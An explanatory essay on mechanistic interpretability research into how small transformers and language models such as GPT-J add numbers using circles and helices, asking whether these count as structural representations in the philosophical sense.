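# Do neural networks that add on circles and helices exploit a structural correspondence with numbers?

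## Adding on a circle, and what makes a likeness a representation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by trial and correction. Nobody writes down the method a network learns, so researchers have to work it out by examining the trained network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Addition is a popular test case because everyone knows the right answers and several ways of reaching them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network placed the numbers on circles and added them by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported something similar in three mid-sized language models,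 which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Those models placed the numbers from 0 to 99 on a helix, roughly a circle stretched out along a line.

People who write about these results tend to call the circles representations without examining the term. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), for instance, describes the small network as representing numbers as rotations and then combining the rotations. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what counts as a representation. On one view, held in different versions by Nicholas Shea and by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski in *Structural representations* (2017), an inner state can represent something by sharing its structure, as a map shares the layout of a town, but only if the system uses the likeness. Whether the circles in an adding network meet that condition depends on details of the arithmetic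 and of the network.

### Residues

At nine o'clock, add five hours. The sum is 14, but a clock face has no 14: the hand passes twelve, starts over and stops at two. Mathematicians write this as 9 + 5 = 2 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. The residue of a number is what remains after division by the modulus, so 14 has residue 2 modulo 12, and 37 has residue 7 modulo 10, which is just its last digit. (The twelve on the dial does the work of zero.)

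Numbers with the same residue are interchangeable in such sums. Since 21 leaves 9 when divided by 12, 21 + 5 must have the same residue as 9 + 5, and both leave 2. One can drop multiples of 12 before, during or after the addition without changing the final residue. But a residue alone doesn't determine the original number, since 7, 37 and 97 all have residue 7 modulo 10.

*Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock and get 2: count up an hour at a time, add normally and then subtract 12, remember the answer, or picture the clock and turn the hand. All four give the same answers on every problem, so a perfect score doesn't show which one a network has learned, or whether it has learned some other method.

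### Numbers as angles

Moving the hand forward adds angles. The twelve hours span 360 degrees, so each hour is 30 degrees. Nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of two. A full turn brings the hand back to its starting place, so there is no need to subtract 12.

A network has no dial. It has lists of numbers, and two numbers are enough to fix a point on a circle: the cosine of the angle, which gives the point's position across, and the sine, which gives its position up or down. To put a number *a* on a circle that repeats every *T* steps, one computes the pair

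(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)),

where 2π is a full turn measured in radians. With *T* = 12, the number 3 becomes (0, 1), 9 becomes (0, −1) and 5 becomes roughly (−0.87, 0.5). Mathematicians measure these angles anticlockwise from the right-hand side of the circle and clockmakers measure clockwise from the top, but the sums come out the same. The cosine alone wouldn't do, since 3 and 9 both have cosine 0 and only the sine tells them apart. Such a pair is a Fourier feature.

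The period of a Fourier feature, *T* in the formula, is how far one counts before the circle repeats. Its frequency is the number of turns around the circle over the whole range of numbers. An ordinary clock, with a range of 12 and a period of 12, has frequency 1. If the hand moves 150 degrees an hour instead of 30, it makes five turns in twelve hours, so the frequency is 5 and the period is 12/5, or 2.4. Clockwise, the hours are then in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Adding the angles still gives the right hour. Nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 30, and their sum, 300 degrees, is the position of two.

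Some frequencies put different hours at the same point. At 60 degrees an hour, 1 and 7 coincide, so the dial keeps only the residue modulo 6. With a prime modulus, every frequency from 1 to one less than the modulus gives each residue its own point. The small networks in this literature use prime moduli, 113 in the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues and 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

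Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, work with a range of 520 numbers and give the *k*-th wave a period of 520/*k* and a frequency of *k*/520, measured in turns per step. From here on, "frequency" instead means the number of turns over the whole range, which is *k* for the *k*-th wave.

To find such features, researchers feed the network every number in turn and use a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the activations vary with each possible period. If a few periods are much stronger than the rest, the network has organised its numbers around those periods. Zhou and colleagues found that periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the number embeddings of many language models. A circle of period 10 keeps a number's last digit, while one of period 2 keeps only whether the number is even or odd. The period-2 circle is just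 two opposite points, because its sine is always zero.

### The parts of a network

The relevant networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a transformer in the order the computation passes through them.

A text enters as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the row has three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign. The **embedding** is a table that gives each token its own vector, which in that network is a list of 128 numbers. The token for 9 is only a label, so any order among the labels has to come from training.

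From the embedding onward, each position in the row carries a running total, the **residual stream**. Every later part takes the stream as input, computes a vector and adds it to the total. **Attention** moves information between positions. At the equals sign, an attention head computes a weight for each position up to and including its own, then brings over a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. This brings information about the two numbers in a sum together at one position. The **MLP layer**, or feedforward block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple bent function to each resulting number (a common choice turns every negative number into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. Without the bend, the MLP could only stretch, rotate and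 mix its input.

A final matrix then turns the stream at the last position into **logits**, one score for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Because every part only adds to the stream, a researcher can calculate how much each part contributed to the score of an answer such as 52. The small network has one round of attention and MLP, while GPT-J, the language model that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, has 28.

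The circles are patterns in the activations, the numbers that the network's parts produce as it processes an input. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes or overwrites a component, for example by setting its activations to zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. If the answers go wrong, the network was relying on something in that component.

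Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. The experimenter can choose two inputs that differ in only one respect, so a change in the output indicates where the network carries that difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the advantage of patching over ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". To complete it, a network has to register that the sentence is English, that it concerns a certain landmark and that a location should follow. Ablation can damage any or all of these. Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and leaves the rest unchanged. For sums, one runs the network on 37 + 15 and saves the activation at the first number, then runs it on 12 + 15 with the saved activation pasted over the one for 12. If the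 logit for 52 rises, the pasted activation carried the information about 37 that the network needed.

The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment tests. Copying activations from a run on the right prompt into a run on the wrong one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were needed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components that must both work to produce the answer. Restoring either one alone does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the result, so an experimenter who only restores components one at a time would miss both. Networks also sometimes have backup components that take over when the usual one fails, which makes the usual one look less important than it is. A patching result may not hold for kinds of prompts that weren't tested.

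### A map and its reader

Suppose a visitor to a strange town uses a paper map to find the station. The printed sheet is the *vehicle*, the physical thing that does the representing. The town is the *target*, what the map is supposed to represent. The *content* is how the vehicle presents the target as being, for instance that the station lies across the river from the church. If the printer has put the station on the wrong bank, the content is false, but the target is still the same town. The *consumer* is whoever or whatever reads the vehicle and acts on it. Here that is the visitor, and in a brain or a network it is some later part of the system.

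The map works because of a *structural correspondence*. Its marks can be paired with places so that a relation among the marks matches a relation among the places. Here, marks close together on the paper are paired with places close together on the ground. A single dot would be little help. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that a map's accuracy or inaccuracy helps to explain why someone reached the station or got lost. They take this explanation to be causal, so that making the map less like the town would make its reader do worse. But they also hold that likeness is "by no means sufficient" to make one thing a representation of another.

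### Why likeness alone is too cheap

They add this because such correspondences are easy to find. If we pair five jars on a shelf, from left to right, with five stations along a railway line, "to the left of" among the jars matches "earlier on the line" among the stations, though nobody arranged the jars to match the stations. The same jars correspond just as well to the five working days. If we order the jars by height instead, and no two are equally tall, "taller than" can match "older than" among five children in a family.

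The jars needn't even be in a sensible order. We can pair them with the stations at random and call one jar "ahead of" another whenever its station comes earlier on the line. This relation is contrived, but it holds among the jars and matches the order of the stations exactly. We can do the same with anything else, as long as there are enough jars. If a structural correspondence were sufficient for representation, the shelf would represent the railway, the week, the children and anything else with five parts in a row. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski mention this worry about the "cheapness" of similarity, and they answer it by counting only similarities that a system can exploit.

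Shuffling the jars would not make any passenger get off at the wrong stop, whereas a visitor would go the wrong way if the streets on the map were redrawn. But the jars could come to represent the railway if someone used them that way, even if the jars and their likeness to the railway stayed the same. For example, if the stationmaster's daughter learned the stops by running her finger along the jars, shuffling them would make her recite the stops in the wrong order.

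A circle of activations can match the structure of modular addition even if the network never uses the match. Once the numbers are evenly spaced around the circle in a suitable order, the correspondence between adding angles and adding residues follows from geometry, whatever the rest of the network does. The researcher also has some freedom in choosing how to pair numbers with angles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime, where earlier analyses had found no tidy set of frequencies. The tidy set appears after one sorts the numbers by exponent, that is, by which power of some fixed number each of them is. Modulo 11, for example, 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, so multiplying 8 by 5 becomes adding 3 and 4, which gives 2⁷, or 7. Those networks may well work this way, but a circle that shows up only under the right sorting needs some evidence that the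 network itself depends on the sorting. Even in plain modular addition, a circle can be present without appearing to be used much. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies with substantial strength in the embedding of their main network, but later parts appeared to use only five to any significant degree.

The first question is whether an adding network uses the likeness between its circles and arithmetic, as the visitor uses the map, or whether only the researcher notices it. The second is what the circles represent if the network does use them. The numbers 37, 47 and 97 share one point on a circle of period 10. That point might represent the number 37 or only the residue 7, and the residue alone is not enough for a language model to answer 52 rather than 62.

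## How small networks add: the clock and the pizza

### The training task

The idea that a network might add by turning a hand around a dial comes from Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a small transformer. The network adds modulo 113, so there are 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of inputs. The researchers trained it on 30% of them, roughly 3,800, going through that set 40,000 times, and held back the other 8,900 or so for testing.

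The task amounts to completing an addition table with more than two thirds of its entries blank. At first the network only memorised the entries it had seen and did badly on the blanks. After about 10,000 passes it also got nearly all of the blanks right. Memorisation alone can't fill in the blanks, so by then the weights must have held some method that works on new pairs.

### The clock

The later parts of the trained network use five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns over the range of 113. At frequency *k*, each step moves the hand by an angle *w* = 2π*k*/113, which is about 44.6 degrees when *k* is 14. At each frequency, the embeddings supply cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for the first number, *a*, and cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for the second, *b*.

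Adding the angles would be trivial if the network had the angles, but it only has coordinates. To get the coordinates of the sum, it needs the identities that schoolchildren learn in trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Every term on the right multiplies a function of *a* by a function of *b*. Most of what a transformer does is weighted addition, which cannot by itself produce a product of two inputs.

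An attention head multiplies the information at each position by the weight it gives that position, so if the weight varies with *b* and the information varies with *a*, the result contains a product of the two. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two heads mostly strengthened the cosines and sines of all five frequencies. The MLP layer has to supply the other products, and 433 of its 512 neurons each fit a formula made of such products at a single frequency. The paper did not explain how the neurons compute them.

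The products do combine in the right way, though. Nanda and colleagues found 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) in the part of the MLP's activations that feeds the cosine at frequency 14. The identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the sizes of these two differ by about 2%. A single cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each of the ten quantities they checked, two for each frequency.

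The network still has to turn a point on a circle into an answer. For every candidate answer *c* it computes

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

This also contains products, but cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are the same for every sum, so the final matrix can store them as fixed weights. In effect, the candidates sit on their own circle, and the score measures how closely the point for *a* + *b* lines up with each one. A candidate in the same direction scores 1, and one in the opposite direction scores −1. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) studied a network that adds modulo 97 and found one circle in its embeddings and a matching one in its output weights.

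For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 can be computed on a circle where one full turn is seven steps of 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.88 + 0.10, which is 0.97 when the terms are not rounded first. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, where 257.1 + 205.7 ends up after one full turn. This is the position of 2, which scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

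### Why one circle is not enough

The right answer wins comfortably when there are seven candidates, but only barely when there are 113. On a circle with one turn over the whole range, the candidates next to the right one score 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes this problem. Changing the frequency only moves the near misses. At frequency 14, the candidates eight places from the right answer score 0.998, and those sixteen places away score 0.994.

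The network fixes this by adding up the scores from several circles. At frequency 35, the candidate eight places away scores −0.99, which cancels its score at frequency 14. The candidate sixteen places away still scores 0.96 at frequency 35, but it scores −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies count equally, the total is 5 for the right answer, 1.4 for the candidate eight places away and 2.6 for the one sixteen places away. Because 113 is prime, each cosine reaches 1 only at the right answer, so all five peak together only there. Nanda and colleagues call this constructive interference, a term from physics.

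The choice of frequencies seems to be largely a matter of luck. Nanda and colleagues trained four other networks from different random starting weights. Each settled on three or four frequencies, but the sets differed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves that a handful of frequencies drawn at random is usually enough. The number needed for the right answer to lead by a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus roughly doubles the number of frequencies. The paper's trained networks followed the same curve. Some networks used only one frequency, but this was rare because the right answer then leads by so little.

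Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) constructs such a solution without training, using formulas for the weights of a simpler network with no attention. Each neuron carries a wave of one frequency. The phases, meaning how far each wave is shifted, are random except for one constraint that makes the waves reinforce each other at the right answer.

### The pizza

The clock depends on multiplication, and attention is the natural place for it. To see what would happen without attention doing this multiplication, Zhong and colleagues trained one set of networks on 80% of the pairs modulo 59, with the attention weights fixed so that both numbers always counted equally. The MLP then receives only the sum of the two embeddings, up to a constant factor. These networks still learned to add perfectly.

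Their embeddings still form circles. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the straight line between them, which lies inside the circle unless the points coincide. Its position follows from another pair of school identities:

(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*), sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The pair on the right is an arrow of length 1 at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, halfway between the angles for *a* and *b*. The factor in front stretches, shrinks or reverses the arrow, depending only on how far apart *a* and *b* are. Averaging removes the 2. So the direction of the midpoint encodes the sum, but at half the angle.

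Pairs whose sums leave the same remainder can have midpoints on opposite sides of the circle. The sums 1 + 1 and 5 + 4 both leave 2 modulo 7, but their midpoints are at 51.4 and 231.4 degrees. This happens because 2 and 9 differ by a full turn on the dial, so their half-angles differ by half a turn. The midpoints of all pairs with the same remainder therefore lie on one line through the centre, some on each side of the centre, and whatever reads the midpoint has to treat the two sides alike. Zhong and colleagues picture the disc cut into slices, with two opposite slices for each answer, and named the method the pizza algorithm. Doubling the angle merges the opposite slices, because half a turn doubled is a full turn.

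The MLP can do the doubling, at least roughly, with absolute values, which ignore the difference between a number and its negative. Two neurons are enough to make one, since one of them passes on a number when it is positive and the other when it is negative. For any angle *t*,

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*.

The two sides agree exactly at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and never differ by more than 0.17. The same method with the axes turned by 45 degrees approximates sin 2*t*.

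For 5 + 4, the average of the two points is (−0.56, −0.70). Its direction is 231.4 degrees and its distance from the centre is 0.90, which is the cosine of half the angle between 5 and 4. Doubling 231.4 gives 462.9, or 102.9 after a full turn, and that is again the position of 2. The approximation with absolute values lands at about 100 degrees, still far closer to 2 than to either neighbour. The final scores then have the same form as the clock's, except for the length of the arrow:

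|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

Researchers can use the extra factor to tell the two methods apart by their scores. In the clock, the score of the right answer doesn't depend on the distance between *a* and *b*, while in the pizza it shrinks as they move apart. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the embeddings of a fixed-attention network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula for about 75%.

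The clock and the pizza start from the same circle but use different facts about it. The clock uses the fact that turning by one angle and then by another corresponds to adding residues. The pizza uses the midpoint of the two positions, and the MLP then doubles the midpoint's angle to get the point for the sum.

### When the two numbers lie opposite each other

The pizza method is weak when *a* and *b* are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On a clock face, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all average to the centre, though their sums are different. With a prime modulus, the circle has an odd number of evenly spaced points, so no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

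The pair 6 and 3 is such a case modulo 7. They also sum to 2, but their points are 154.3 degrees apart and the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, which scales all the scores down by the same factor. The table gives each candidate's score for the worked sums, using exact doubling.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, 5 + 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
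| Pizza, 5 + 4 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.56 | −0.20 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Pizza, 6 + 3 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Pizza, 6 + 3, frequency 2 | −0.81 | −0.20 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Pizza, 6 + 3, both circles | −0.86 | −0.06 | 1.12 | −0.06 | −0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On the single circle, the right answer to 6 + 3 still scores highest, but only by 0.08, and a little noise in the weights could reverse that. On a circle with two turns, 6 and 3 are only 51.4 degrees apart, so their midpoint is near the rim and the lead is large again. In a pizza network, several circles together suppress the near misses, as they do in the clock, and also compensate for pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle but closer together on another.

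Results from trained networks support this. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a fixed-attention network to one circle, it answered only 32.8% of sums correctly, and its errors were concentrated at particular distances between *a* and *b*. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. A network with ordinary attention, also using three circles, answered every sum correctly.

### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

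The formula with two absolute values shows that doubling is possible, but trained networks don't do quite the same thing. They use many more neurons, with coefficients that look haphazard. One network that Zhong and colleagues examined uses 44 neurons for a single circle. They fed in every pair and confirmed from the outputs that the MLP doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates how it does so.

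They studied fixed-attention networks that add modulo 59 and found that nearly every neuron has one main frequency and two phases. The input phase, φ, sets the direction the neuron responds to. Its activation is largest when the midpoint lies in that direction, falls off on either side, and is zero over the opposite half of the circle. The output phase sets which candidate answers the neuron boosts. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

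So each neuron contributes its activation multiplied by a weight of the form cos(*wc* + 2φ), and the layer adds up the contributions. Yip and colleagues recognised this as a standard way of estimating the area under a curve, in which one cuts the area into thin rectangles and adds them. Each neuron is a rectangle. Its phase says where along the curve it stands, the product of activation and weight gives its height, and the strength of its connections gives its width. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral, and this one has an exact value:

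∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs once around the circle and ReLU is the bend that turns negative numbers into zero. The half angle goes in on the left and the full angle comes out on the right.

The doubling comes from the weights. As φ goes around the circle once, the activation rises and falls in a single hump, then stays at zero for half the circle. This hump can be built from smooth waves that complete one cycle, two cycles, and so on. The weights complete two cycles, so multiplying the hump by them and summing over the circle cancels everything except the hump's two-cycle wave, which sits at twice the midpoint's angle. Moving the midpoint to the opposite side of the circle shifts the hump by half a turn, which leaves the two-cycle wave unchanged. Opposite slices therefore get the same score without a separate step to merge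 them.

A finite layer can only approximate the integral. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied in most detail, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone, but that limit is much looser, between 48% and 70%. In only 100 of the 151 networks they trained did every neuron have the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Within those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies they checked.

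He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phase in a plainer network without attention, which adds modulo 23. They then replaced the ReLU bend in the trained network with other functions. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, which give a number and its negative the same result. With the cube, or with no bend, it got about 4% right, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. ReLU is half the number plus half its absolute value. When the phases are evenly spread, the first term cancels out across the neurons, leaving the absolute value term, which is the same for opposite midpoints.

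Opposite pairs remain a weakness even with the rectangles and the doubled phase, because the length of the arrow multiplies every neuron's contribution equally. Zhong and colleagues noticed that each main circle came with a companion on which every step covers twice the angle. Two numbers half a turn apart on the main circle coincide on the companion, so their midpoint there is on the rim. The network reverses the sign of this midpoint, which gives the full angle *w*(*a* + *b*) without doubling. The companion then adds −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the scores. For 6 + 3 modulo 7, this raises the right answer's score by 0.90. For numbers that are close together, the companion lowers the right answer's score, so the companions by themselves got only 16.7% of sums right.

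Zhong and colleagues thought the companions hardly mattered once training was over. In a footnote, they put the accuracy of the three main circles without them at 99.7%, though their main text gives 91.4% for three circles. Yip and colleagues found a larger effect on the scores. In their network, the clock's formula explained 98% of the variation in the final scores, and the pizza's explained 86%. For the contribution from the absolute-value half of ReLU alone, the pizza's formula explained 99% and the clock's 85%. The main circles were using the pizza method, and the doubled frequency filled in its weak spots until the output resembled a clock's. Results like these are part of a dispute over whether the two methods are really distinct. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not arise naturally in trained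 networks.

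## How language models add two-digit numbers on a helix

The small networks were trained only on sums that wrap around, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text and has to answer 52 to 37 + 15. To find out whether language models also add on circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark took GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between six and eight billion weights, and gave each of them all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

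This range kept every number to a single token. The largest sum is 198, while GPT-J has one token for each number up to 361 and the other two models go higher. The prompt "37+15=" worked better with a short instruction in front, such as "Output ONLY a number." With the instruction, GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three did worse when the numbers were large. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J rather than the more accurate Llama because GPT-J's MLP layers have a simpler design.

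### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on single numbers and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform showed strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, the same periods Zhou and colleagues had found in the embeddings of many models. The activations also drift steadily as the numbers grow. The numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost in order along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

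The proposed formula puts the line and the circles together:

helix(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

*B*(*a*) is a list of nine numbers computed from *a* alone. The matrix *C* gives each of the nine its own direction in the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J. The paper calls the resulting shape, in which four circles share one line, a generalized helix.

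The table gives the line term and the four angles for 37, 15 and their sum.

| Number | Line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |
| 15 | 15 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 54° |
| 52 | 52 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 187.2° |

In every column, the first two entries add up to the third once full turns are dropped. A network that could add angles on each circle separately would therefore produce the helix for 52 without carrying a one from the units to the tens. The numbers 52 and 152 have the same four angles, so they differ only in the line term.

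Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the Fourier transform. Including period 100 was partly a judgement. They distrusted long waves in general, but kept this one because it was strong and because people write numbers in base ten. Period 2 stood out in the transform when they analysed 360 numbers but disappeared when they analysed 361. A transform over 361 numbers measures only waves that fit into 361 a whole number of times. A wave of period 2 falls halfway between two of those, so its strength spreads over the neighbouring waves. They kept period 2 because it mattered in their patching tests and because many neurons responded to it.

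To fit the formula, they used principal component analysis to reduce the residual stream at the first number's token to 100 dimensions, then found the entries of *C* by linear regression. They did this separately for each layer. They also tried helices with fewer circles and kept the periods that did best in patching. For Pythia-6.9B, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100.

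Nine adjustable weights per dimension is a lot for only a hundred numbers, so a close fit might mean little. One check fitted a circle of period 100 to every number that doesn't end in 3, then placed 3, 13 and so on up to 93 on it. They fell about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. The helix also worked in patching tests on numbers left out of the fit.

The directions in *C* are mostly at right angles to one another, so a later layer can read the period-10 circle, for example, with little interference from the rest. The exception is the sine direction of the period-100 circle, which overlaps with the line.

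### From two helices to one

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, each with 16 attention heads and an MLP of 16,384 neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark divide its addition into four stages. At first, the helices for 37 and 15 are on their own tokens. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both to the last token, where the model predicts the answer. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices into one for 52. Finally, the MLPs of layers 19 to 27, with some contribution from attention, turn that helix into logits.

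The evidence for this division comes from patching one part at a time. A part's total effect is how much the right answer's logit rises when the part's activation is replaced with its activation from a run on the right addition problem. Some of this effect reaches the logits directly, and the rest passes through later parts. Path patching replaces the activation only along the direct route, so it measures the direct effect. A part with a large total effect but a small direct one supplies something that later layers use.

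Patching 17 of the 448 attention heads gave 80% of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted 20 heads, which together gave 83.9%, into three groups. Eleven attend to the two numbers and work mainly through later MLPs, and the helices for *a* and *b* describe their output well. Five, four of them in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last token and write the helix for *a* + *b* directly to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, output all three helices, so they may help to build the sum. Replacing the real outputs of the 20 heads with the helices for their group recovered almost 80% of the heads' combined effect.

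The MLPs have much more influence on the answer. Eleven of the 28, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, account for 95% of their joint effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for *a* + *b* fits their output increasingly well, while most of their effect is still indirect. At layer 19 the fit worsens and the direct effect grows. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as the point where GPT-J stops building the helix and starts reading an answer from it.

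They then estimated the effect of each of GPT-J's more than 450,000 neurons. That was too many to patch one by one, so they used the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. When they fixed all but the top 1% (4,587 neurons) at their average activations, the model still got 80% of the prompts right. Nearly three quarters of those top neurons are in the eleven important MLPs.

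For each of them, the paper models the preactivation, the number that enters the neuron before the bend:

*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *c*ₜ *t* + Σ *c*ₜ,ᴛ cos(2π(*t* − *d*ₜ,ᴛ)/*T*)

Here *t* runs over *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and *T* over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each *c* sets the weight of its term, and each *d* sets where its wave peaks, so each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers. If a neuron's only large term is the one for *a* + *b* with period 10, and that term's *d* is 2, the neuron's input is greatest when the sum ends in 2, as it does for 37 + 15, 40 + 2 and 61 + 31.

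Replacing the real preactivations with the modelled ones preserved roughly 75% of the performance. The terms for *a* and *b* are largest in neurons before layer 19, and the terms for *a* + *b* are largest from layer 19 on, which agrees with the division drawn from the MLPs' outputs. The late neurons raise and lower the logits of candidate answers periodically, often with the same period as the wave they respond to. The most common period in the final logits is 10, and most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10.

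### What the GPT-J study left open

Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 carry out the multiplication at the center of the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate it in the weights. They identified a helix for each input number, a helix for the sum, and a few layers in between.

A pizza network would produce much the same evidence, because it starts from the same circles and ends at the same point for the sum. The paper cites the pizza algorithm as a reason for caution and says that a language model may combine the clock with other methods. So there is good evidence that GPT-J adds on circles, but it supports the clock in particular less strongly than the paper's headings suggest.

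The account also fits Llama3.1-8B worst, though it is the best of the three models at addition. Llama has helices on its number tokens like the other two, but at the last token the helix for *a* + *b* explains much less of what the model does. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the cause is its gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the two together. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, but they did not investigate it.

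Models such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, which give every digit its own token, need extra steps to combine 3 and 7 before they can represent 37 on a helix. The helix may also be only part of how these models represent numbers. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, the helix did worse in patching than a representation with the same number of dimensions found by principal component analysis.

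### Newer and larger models

Later work supports the first stage, in which models represent numbers on circles. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest waves in the embeddings were the same in all eight models. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's activations, on numbers in ordinary sentences rather than in sums. A probe that assumes numbers are encoded as a mixture of sine waves recovered the number with over 80% accuracy at every layer except some of the first and last. Probes trained on one middle layer also worked on others.

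Longer numbers take several tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues found that the activations at a number's last token also encode its earlier tokens. They could decode the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, though accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens. None of this shows that a model adds by combining the circles, since a probe can recover information that the network never uses.

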